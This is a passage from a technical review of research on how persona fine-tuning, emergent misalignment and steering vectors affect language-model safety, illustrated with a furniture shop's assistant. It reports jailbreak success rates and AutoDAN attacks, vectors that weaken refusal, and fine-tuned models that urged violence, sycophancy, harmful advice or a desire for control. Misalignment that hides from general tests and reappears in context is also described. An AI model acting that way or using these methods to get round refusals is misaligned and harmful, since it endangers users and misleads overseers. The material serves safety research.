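1. Give the original model a system prompt that describes the character. Call this the role version.
2. Make an unsafe version by adding instructions to be disrespectful and dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits.
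3. For each training question x and answer y, measure how much more probable each version makes the answer than the original model does without a prompt.
4. Flag the example if the unsafe version raises the probability more than the role version does.
5. Train on all the examples as usual, but add a penalty when the model departs from its original behaviour on the flagged ones.

With π for the probability that a version gives to an answer, the two scores in step 3 are

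s_role = log [π_role(y|x) / π_original(y|x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y|x) / π_original(y|x)]

Suppose a developer is training a model to play a pirate, and the training data contains two answers to a question about a stained sofa. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | log π_original | log π_role | log π_unsafe | s_role | s_unsafe | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Arr, try soapy water, matey" | −50 | −42 | −45 | 8 | 5 | No |
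| "Live with it, ye fool" | −60 | −57 | −51 | 3 | 9 | Yes |

The original model's probability appears in both scores, so it cancels out when they are compared. The rule therefore flags an answer whenever the unsafe prompt makes it more probable than the character prompt alone does. This means it can flag answers that aren't dangerous, such as the rude pirate's.

Training then minimises

L = L_CE + λ L_KL

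L_CE is the usual training loss, which falls as the model's answers come closer to the character's. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities on the flagged examples have moved from the original ones. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose at one point in the second answer the original model gives a polite word 80% probability and a rude one 20%. If training moves these to 50% and 50%, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22. If it moves them to 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.83. With λ = 0.5, the penalties are 0.11 and 0.42. The model can therefore become a little ruder with only a small penalty, but a complete reversal incurs a much larger one.

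The next table shows the results for Llama-3-8B with full-weight fine-tuning, averaged over ten characters. ROSE is an existing method that makes the model less likely to choose unsafe words as it writes, without changing the fine-tuned weights.

| Method | Role-play score | AdvBench refusals | Jailbreak refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.50 | 98.46% | 78.80% |
| Ordinary role-play training | 26.62 | 76.40% | 46.10% |
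| Penalty on randomly chosen examples | 25.64 | 87.25% | 46.42% |
| SaRFT | 26.91 | 92.50% | 62.48% |
| Ordinary training plus ROSE | 23.67 | 97.71% | 72.18% |

SaRFT recovered about 16 of the 22 points lost on AdvBench without lowering the role-play score. Penalizing randomly chosen examples, rather than those SaRFT selects by score, achieved roughly two-thirds of that recovery. Selecting by score made more difference against jailbreaks, where SaRFT recovered half the loss and the random penalty recovered almost nothing.

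Under some attacks, models trained with SaRFT still refused much less often than the original model. The original refused every request disguised by AutoDAN, which writes jailbreak prompts automatically. Ordinary role-play training cut the refusal rate to 29.9%, and SaRFT raised it only to 48.2%. ROSE restored more refusals overall but lost more than half of the improvement in role-play. SaRFT also needs tuning, because the researchers set λ separately for each character, model and type of fine-tuning.

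### Training a safe role

A developer might also train a principled character into a model as a defence. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* with a fictional character who is honest, kind and polite. A larger model played this character and answered about 600 questions from personality tests and a values survey, then turned them into everyday scenarios, such as meeting the neighbours after a move. The researchers added 240 refusals of harmful requests in the character's voice and fine-tuned six small models on the whole set.

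They also trained each model on an ordinary dataset of nearly identical size, made up of the same 240 harmful requests with refusals in a neutral voice, plus general conversation. This is close to the control that the role-play study lacked, but it tests whether a good persona adds safety rather than whether a bad one removes it.

The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs), so lower is safer. Base models have had no post-training, and Instruct models have been trained to act as assistants. In the last two columns, the researchers forced each reply to begin with a phrase agreeing to help, which prevents a model from refusing by opening with "I cannot". Those two columns cover fewer test sets, so they are best compared only with each other.

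| Model | Original | Ordinary training | Safe-role training | Ordinary, forced opening | Safe role, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| LRC-4B, base | 37.2% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
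| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

On the base models, most of the improvement in the standard tests came from training with refusals, with or without the role. The role made the clearest difference when the researchers forced the opening of the model's response, cutting the attack success rate by more than half in all four base models. On the two Instruct models, which are closer to what a business would use, training with the role did slightly worse than ordinary training in the standard tests and gave mixed results with a forced opening.

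The safe role also reduced over-refusal. After safe-role training, Llama 3.1 8B fully answered 54.0% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, compared with 30.0% after ordinary training. It still failed to fully answer nearly half of them, which would frustrate many customers.

Pang and colleagues also gave LRC-4B the same role through a system prompt. The prompt lowered its ASR from 37.2% to 33.0%, compared with 18.8% after safe-role training, and they conclude that training the role into the weights is much more robust. But safe-role training also included 240 refusals, which the prompted model was not trained on. Ordinary training with refusals lowered the ASR to 22.2%, so the role itself accounts for only about 3 points of the trained model's improvement, compared with about 4 points when it is in the prompt. With a forced opening, the role lowers the ASR by about 8 points either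 way. These are rough estimates for one small model, but they give little reason to think that this role protects better in the weights than in the prompt.

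## How far does a fine-tuned persona spread beyond its training data?

Suppose the furniture shop fine-tunes its assistant on support dialogues, then tests it on questions about sofas, deliveries and returns. The training has changed weights that the model also uses for every other subject. A customer who strains his back moving a wardrobe may ask the assistant how many painkillers he can take, but the shop's test contains nothing like that question.

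Harmful answers within the training subject are also poor evidence that anything has spread. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it. They count behaviour as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning causes it, if both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training subject, and if the model hasn't merely become less capable. They therefore leave out requests for malware when they test a model trained on insecure code.

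### Broad harm from narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Domingues and colleagues, for example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity.

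Betley and colleagues had a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, to exclude gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, by this measure, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. At a rate of 6%, a tester who reads 20 answers has a 29% chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

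The researchers also trained a model on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This suggests that the intent behind the training examples matters more than the code itself. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, the pattern didn't hold. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%. Both rates are low, so this is only weak evidence against the original result, but that result may not carry over to small models.

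### Does training strengthen a persona the model already has?

Betley and colleagues' examples never asked the model to take on a character, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain the effect through personas in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. In their account, a model learns to imitate many characters during its first stage of training, including criminals and people who give sarcastic bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad answers about car repair, for example, strengthens one of these characters because doing so makes those answers more probable. The same character also gives bad answers on other subjects.

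The OpenAI team first showed that training on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one of the subjects caused broad misalignment, and training on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

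They then analyzed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that researchers can add to or subtract from the activations to steer the model. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ones whose activity rose most after the bad training and tested what each did. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

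The same feature was strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character, which links the fine-tuning result to the role-play prompts discussed earlier. There was also some evidence in plain text. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, the phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this on four open-weight models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. In one model, steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62%. They also steered three of the models with features picked at random from those that had changed most. This almost never caused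 coherent misalignment, so disturbing a model's activations does not by itself explain the effect.

Only a fifth of the features selected as likely causes of misalignment produced it when used for steering, and the features that changed most during training weren't the most effective ones. Villainous content alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on human-written web pages about villains and domination didn't reliably cause it, although question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material produced clear changes.

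Nadaf tested the persona account during training. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B that separated a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. This weakens the support for the persona account, because the model had not learned the behavior that was supposed to spread.

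### Two other explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the harm spreads according to similarity to the training data and that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After harmful fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data got the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 means that harmfulness fell with every increase in distance. The correlation was close to zero in the original models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

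If fine-tuning simply installed an evil persona, a model prompted to be evil should show the same pattern. Across four models, the correlation for the prompted version averaged only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 on one model to +0.69 on another. The experiment is good evidence against a complete switch of character, but weaker evidence against the persona account as Wang and colleagues state it, because a strengthened persona could itself appear more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

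The similarity account also explains why the form of the data matters. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment. Misalignment directions didn't always transfer between datasets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one taken from an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A developer who reuses a direction from another fine-tuned model could therefore increase misalignment.

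In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different personas. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. The same character's answers to the same question also became much less consistent. Much of this damage comes from fine-tuning in general, since training on secure code raised GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48% and, across the four models, reduced consistency by most of the amount that insecure code did. The larger change after insecure code suggests that harmful data has an additional effect. For testers, this means fine-tuning could alter how a model plays any persona a later prompt gives it.

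These accounts are partly compatible, and none has been established over the others. For example, training may strengthen a persona, while similarity to the training data may determine where that persona appears.

### Predicting the spread from one subject to another

A tester may not need to settle the mechanism if the amount of spread is predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied this with five models: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which is a state-space model. They trained two personas:

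- The unsafe persona gives dangerous advice, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to start with stairs and skip the protective gear. The researchers trained it on either medical advice or extreme sports, and also tested it on subjects such as cooking, cybersecurity and DIY.
- The sycophantic persona agrees with whatever the user believes. They trained it on either legal or medical advice, and also tested it on finance, security and sport.

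For each trained model, a judge measured the share of answers that showed the persona inside the training subject, p_in, and in another subject, p_out. Across models and training settings, the two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + bΦ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which converts a rate into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the curve's area to its left. The curve is centred on 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Half its area lies to the left of 0, so the probit of 50% is 0. The probit of 84% is about 1, that of 97.7% is about 2, and that of 10% is about −1.28.

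The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to move. Going from 50% to 84% is one step, and so is going from 84% to 97.7%. The slope b is the number of steps the outside rate moves for each step the inside rate moves. The intercept a sets the height of the line.

Suppose training raises the rate of unsafe medical answers by one step, from 50% to 84%, and the rate of unsafe DIY answers starts at 10%, or −1.28 steps. With a slope of 0.63, the DIY rate rises to −1.28 + 0.63 = −0.65, which is about 26%. With a slope of 0.37, it rises to −0.91, or about 18%. The table continues the example for another step.

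| Unsafe medical answers | Probit | Unsafe DIY answers, slope 0.63 | Unsafe DIY answers, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 84% | 1 | 26% | 18% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 49% | 29% |

The 10% starting point is invented, but Mukherjee and colleagues measured the slopes from medical to DIY advice when they trained only the first three layers (0.63) or only the last three (0.37). In the bottom row, the rise from 84% to 97.7% within the training subject looks like a small further change, but with the steeper slope, unsafe DIY advice almost doubles. Anyone who tests only within the training subject would miss that increase.

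### What changes the slope?

When the researchers trained all the layers, most of the usual settings had little effect on the line. Lower learning rates weakened the persona outside the training subject mainly because they weakened it inside the subject. The next table compares some of these settings for the unsafe persona on Qwen2.5-14B. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly during training.

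| Training choice | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Moved results along much the same line |
| Amount of weight decay | Differences of at most 0.13 |
| LoRA or full-weight fine-tuning | Differences of at most 0.13 |
| Last three layers or all layers | Typically 0.28 lower with the last three |

Across all five models, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. A lower slope doesn't guarantee less harm, because its line may start higher, so the researchers also paired training runs whose inside rates were within two percentage points of each other. Training the last layers gave the lower outside rate in 63% of these pairs, with a median difference of 2 points. Where both inside rates were at least 50%, those figures rose to 94% and 28 points. So the choice of layers matters mainly once the model has learned the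 persona well.

The reason is unknown and may have little to do with personas. When the team trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, the link between scores on familiar and unfamiliar material also weakened as they trained later layers.

None of this kept sycophancy within the training subject. The rate was about the same outside that subject as inside it, whether the researchers trained the first or the last layers. If that pattern extends to furniture, a shop that accidentally trains its assistant to agree with customers about bookcases should expect it to agree with them about as often on medicines.

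Steering produced yet another pattern. The researchers built steering vectors from a Qwen2.5-14B model fine-tuned on unsafe medical advice, then added them to the original model, one layer at a time and at several strengths. Middle layers gave the most unsafe answers, while early and late layers often gave few. The slope between subjects was noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth. The experiment covered only one model and one persona, but it means a developer can't find the safest layers to train by checking which respond least to steering.

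### What can a tester infer from the training subject?

A high rate inside the training subject is a good reason to test other subjects. Estimating the rate in another subject from it requires a line fitted to measurements of both rates across enough models. Those models must also have been trained in the same way, since a line fitted on models with all layers trained would probably overestimate the spread when only the last three layers are trained.

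Even then, a new model may not follow the line. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the new model's average. The median was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 unsafe-advice tests scored below zero. OLMo-3-7B was one of the exceptions, with a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medical advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

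The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas, which is larger than the gap between 26% and 18% in the worked example. A developer can use the line to see that a persona has probably spread, but not to confirm that the outside rate is below some small limit.

The measured rate also depends on the judge. The researchers' own judge labelled 25.4% of a set of about 547,000 medical and DIY answers unsafe, while GPT-4o, using Betley and colleagues' stricter scoring, labelled only 4.3% of the same answers misaligned. The slopes were broadly similar, but a tester who used one judge for answers inside the training subject and the other for answers outside it could not meaningfully compare the rates.

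The subjects in this study were all forms of advice. Li, Dai and colleagues changed the outcome considerably by switching between advice and code, so a line fitted on advice may not hold for an assistant that writes code or issues refunds. The line also tracks a single trait across subjects. The shop can't use it to predict whether training for warmth will produce sycophancy, or how many refusals role-play fine-tuning will remove, because sycophancy and refusal are different behaviours from the ones the developer trained.

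For the same reason, a single overall score for harm outside the training subject can mislead. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

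Passing tests on unrelated questions doesn't show that a model is aligned either. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the harmful data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, hid the misalignment in general tests, but it reappeared on prompts that resembled the training context. The shop should therefore include some test questions on new subjects that are written like its support dialogues, such as one in which a customer gives an order number and then asks about painkillers.

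## What does steering a persona do to safety?

The furniture shop could also add a warmth vector while the model runs, without changing its weights. This avoids the risk of training effects spreading to other subjects, but the vector acts on every reply, including replies to harmful requests. Even a vector built entirely from harmless text can change how often a model refuses.

### Harmless vectors can weaken refusal

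Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two vectors that a business might plausibly want. The first, a compliance vector, was meant to stop a model declining harmless requests. They built it from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a short refusal and a short agreement to help, and added it at nine layers with a steering coefficient of about 1.3. The second made a model answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. They built it from 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, and added it at one layer, with a strength that was adjusted automatically at each token.

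Both vectors worked as intended. On Gemma-7B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

The researchers then sent the steered models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, without any jailbreak. With the compliance vector, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate rose from 2% to 38.5%, although an appendix gives 4% and 36% for what appears to be the same test. With the JSON vector, Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 0% to 11.5%.

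Steering also helped attackers who could neither see nor change the vector. One automated attack repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, using the model's replies as feedback. Against Llama-2-7B, it succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

The compliance result is less surprising, because that vector is meant to suppress refusals and acts on harmful and harmless requests alike. The JSON result is more worrying for persona steering, since a data format has nothing to do with refusing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues also measured refusals on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, using two automatic judges.

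| Model | Vector | Refusals, RoBERTa judge | Refusals, Mistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 85% | 90% |
| | Compliance | 79% | 83% |
| | JSON | 75% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 25% | 86% |
| | Compliance | 11% | 30% |
| | JSON | 23% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | None | 85% | 90% |
| | Compliance | 53% | 68% |
| | JSON | 70% | 85% |

The judges' scores for the unsteered Llama-3-8B differ by 61 points, so the absolute rates are not very reliable. Refusals fell in every comparison, but the JSON vector lowered them by only 3 to 5 points when scored by the Mistral judge.

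A small change in how the compliance vector was built removed most of its harm. The researchers built a new version from 50 harmless instructions paired with agreement and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. With this vector, Llama-3-8B had an ASR of 5% without an attack, close to the unsteered 4%, and refused only 1% of harmless requests. Under the automated attack, the ASR was 76%, compared with 73% for the unsteered model and 93% with the original compliance vector. This was a preliminary test on one model, but the shop could try something similar by including some warm refusals among the examples for its warmth vector.

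### How can a vector for one thing change another?

The two vectors changed the model's token probabilities most at the start of a reply, where a model usually either apologizes or agrees to help. Once it has agreed, it tends to go on to help.

Xiong and colleagues suggest a simple picture of what happens inside the model. Suppose it refuses when its activations h score highly enough along a direction w that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering changes that score from w · h to

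w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The effect on refusal depends on the steering coefficient α and on w · v, the overlap between the refusal direction w and the steering vector v. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 2.5, and a harmful request scores 3. A formatting vector of length 1 points mostly in other directions but has an overlap of −0.28 with w. At α = 1 it lowers the score to 2.72 and the model still refuses, but at α = 2 it lowers the score to 2.44 and the model answers.

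Yuxiao Li and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, link changes in attack success rate (ASR) to a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction. This overlap seems to predict part of the damage that steering does to safety.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025) reported that random vectors can weaken refusal too, which overlap with the refusal direction can't easily explain. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector of length 1 typically overlaps any given direction by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. At α = 2, that would move the score in the example by only 0.03. Random vectors may therefore weaken refusal in another way, perhaps by pushing activations outside the range that later layers can process properly.

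The random-vector result means that no experiment on steered personas can attribute a change in safety to the persona's direction by comparing it with the unsteered model alone. Suppose the shop's warmth vector raises ASR by 6 points. If 20 random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers, raise it by 1 to 9 points, the shop has learned that steering at this strength is risky, but nothing about the effect of warmth. If the random vectors change ASR by at most 1 point, the direction of the warmth vector is probably responsible.

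Random vectors leave some behaviors unchanged, which makes them a useful control. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B chose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and a direction in its activations predicted its choices. When this "preference vector" was added to the tokens of one task and subtracted from those of the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. A random vector of the same size had no effect on the choice.

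### Which personality traits raise or lower the attack success rate?

Many persona experiments use a method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages a trait and one that discourages it. The model under study answers the same questions with each prompt, and the researchers subtract its average activations with the discouraging prompts from its average activations with the encouraging ones.

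Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used this recipe to build a vector for each end of each Big Five scale. They added the vectors one at a time to Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 20 with α = 1, and measured ASR on AdvBench. The unsteered model's ASR was 25.3%. In the table, trait scores run from 0 to 100.

| Trait added | Trait score, before → after | Change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 63.3 → 88.4 | +4.5 |
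| Careless | 2.8 → 83.8 | +3.8 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 → 85.0 | +1.2 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 → 12.6 | +0.6 |
| Calm | 96.1 → 96.6 | −0.3 |
| Dependable | 93.5 → 93.7 | −0.4 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 → 95.9 | −1.2 |
| Solitary | 30.5 → 46.3 | −1.3 |
| Nervous | 13.0 → 45.6 | −4.2 |
| Consistent | 51.1 → 69.2 | −4.8 |

Steering toward dependability and compassion, the traits the shop wants, hardly changed the attack success rate (ASR). The unsteered model already scored above 90 on both traits, so the vectors could add little visible personality. These figures don't cover personas that combine the two traits, as some do in Li and colleagues' comparison of steering and prompting.

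Feng and colleagues conclude that a model becomes less safe when it takes on a trait, but stays as safe as before when it resists the trait or already has it. The table matches the second claim. It matches the first for carelessness and inventiveness, but not for nervousness, which rose by 32.6 points while ASR fell.

All the changes are also small enough to be partly noise. With a test the size of AdvBench and an ASR near 25%, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 5 points between two independent samples. Reusing the same requests, as here, should narrow that margin, but the results have no confidence intervals. They also lack a random-vector control. The inventiveness and consistency vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and a random vector and its negative could also push ASR in opposite directions, so the opposite results for these two traits don't show that the trait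 itself matters.

The starting ASR of 25.3% is also puzzling, because Zhao and colleagues, whose role-play training was discussed earlier, found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 99.04% of AdvBench requests before any training. The two teams may have used different judges or different versions of the requests. Either way, the changes in ASR are easier to compare with each other than with results from other studies.

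Making the shop's assistant anxious would be a poor defence even if the 4.2-point improvement is real. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't test whether an anxious model also starts refusing harmless questions about sofas.

### Does the vector's effect depend on the persona in the prompt?

A steering vector can have a different effect when the model already has a persona in its prompt. Gilg and colleagues derived their preference vector from the default assistant, but it also controlled the choices of six prompted personas. On average, those personas chose the steered task about 5% of the time at one extreme of steering and 95% at the other.

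In open-ended conversation, the vector seemed to amplify whichever persona was active. It made an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, but produced no measurable evil in the default assistant. It could also override refusals of harmful prompts. The steering results come only from Gemma-3-27B, and the same approach produced no comparable effect on the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Still, the results give the shop a good reason to test its warmth vector with its actual system prompt as well as an empty one.

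Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's activations that runs from the assistant to characters such as ghosts and tricksters. One way such a direction could help with safety is as a warning, because the position of the activations along it shows how far the model has moved from its default persona, for example during a long conversation that resembles therapy.

The other is to hold the model near that default by restricting its activations to a region along the axis. Suppose readings are usually above 4 and the developer sets 4 as the minimum. If a token's reading falls to 2.5, the code adds 1.5 units in the assistant direction, but it leaves a reading of 5 unchanged. Ordinary steering would add the same vector in both cases, so this method interferes less with a model that hasn't drifted.

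Steering a model back towards its default persona may weaken a character the developer asked for, such as a pirate, along with any harmful behaviour. Distance from the default also doesn't reliably indicate danger, because a harmless bard is far from it too. And the meaning of a direction in the model's activations can change between personas. Gilg and colleagues' probe, a linear model that estimates preferences from activations, scored harmful tasks below harmless ones for the default assistant but above them for the evil persona. A monitor calibrated on one persona could therefore give misleading results when another is active.

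### Steering during fine-tuning

Preventative steering uses a trait's vector during fine-tuning to keep the trait out of the weights. Chen and Arditi recommended this method after follow-up experiments in 2025 because it preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They didn't test whether it changed refusals.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) ran that test for two traits, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches each trait, while adding the trait's vector at one layer. They repeated the training with steering coefficients from 0 (no steering) to 3.

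The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench for the two ends of the range. The last column shows how strongly the finished model still expressed the unwanted trait, which was 89% to 100% after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training data | Model | ASR, coefficient 0 | ASR, coefficient 3 | Trait expression, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
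| | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Without steering (the coefficient 0 column), fine-tuning on the hallucination data gave each model an ASR 43 to 53 points higher than fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. Steering with the hallucination vector may therefore have mostly prevented damage that the training would otherwise have done. Tang and colleagues don't report ASR for the original models, so it is unclear whether the steered models were safer or less safe than the originals.

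The hallucination vector reduced ASR more than it reduced hallucination, the trait it was meant to suppress. Most of the fall in ASR had occurred by a coefficient of 1.25, when all three models still expressed the trait more than 96% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector is partly entangled with refusal. Steering may instead have made the models learn less from the data in general. The high trait scores don't rule this out, because a trait can weaken considerably before a score near its ceiling starts to fall. Training with a random vector of the same length would help separate the two explanations, but the audit doesn't include that condition.

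With sycophancy, the measured effect of steering on safety depended on the benchmark. Besides HarmBench, the researchers used StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful a reply is, and the unsafe questions in XSTest. On Qwen2.5-14B, raising the steering coefficient from 0 to 3 left the HarmBench result unchanged, lowered the StrongREJECT score from 67% to 61%, and raised unsafe compliance on XSTest from 42% to 59%. On Llama, the HarmBench result got worse, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell slightly, from 8.5% to about 6.5%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that steering improved safety, reduced it or had no effect.

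Even hallucination steering, which greatly improved safety, did not eliminate unsafe compliance. At high coefficients, unsafe compliance approached zero on HarmBench and StrongREJECT for both Qwen models, but on XSTest it levelled off at roughly 25% to 30% for the smaller model and 37% to 43% for the larger.

The changes in safety did not show up in general-knowledge scores. For any one model and trait, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across the coefficients, and the text stayed as coherent as before. The main argument for preventative steering was that it preserves these scores, but a developer who checked only them would have missed a 68-point change in attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B.

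The smaller differences are weak evidence, because each figure comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval. The HarmBench percentages that the paper gives to one decimal place all fit a test of 159 requests. If the test was that size, harmful answers for sycophancy on Llama rose from 13 to 19, which could easily be chance. The falls of 39 to 85 percentage points with hallucination are far too large to be chance, though a second training run might give falls of a different size. On Llama, ASR with hallucination fell to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at 3.

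The audit leaves ordinary steering largely untested. Tang and colleagues subtracted the same vectors from the original models during inference, but measured only the traits and coherence. This method suppressed the traits most completely, keeping both below 6%, but on Llama, subtracting the hallucination vector at a coefficient of 3 cut coherence to 40%.

### What else does steering damage?

Several groups have built test suites to catch such side effects. SteeringSafety covers nine kinds of safety-related behaviour, and FaithSteer-BENCH checks whether steering stays reliable as conditions change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines tests for more kinds of damage in one suite, SteerScope. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2.

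They tested whether each method could make the model bring up a given concept, with up to 500 concepts. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it brought up the concept, on relevance to the user's request and on fluency. The table shows changes from the unmodified Gemma-2-9B on English requests. The fixed vector is the difference between average activations with and without the concept, much like the shop's warmth vector. The learned method, by Heyman and Vandeputte, varies its strength from token to token.

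| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Fixed steering vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Learned steering | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The fixed vector achieved less than half the prompt's gain and lost about ten times as much relevance. The random vector had little effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the damage from the fixed vector. Learned steering expressed the concept most strongly but had more side effects than the prompt.

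Yang and colleagues averaged 11 side effects, including losses in mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness, more social bias, and changes in attack success rate and over-refusal. No steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also having a worse average. The average weighted all 11 measures equally, but the result also held for more than 99.8% of a million random sets of weights. When the weights were concentrated on only a few measures, it held for 89% of sets on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

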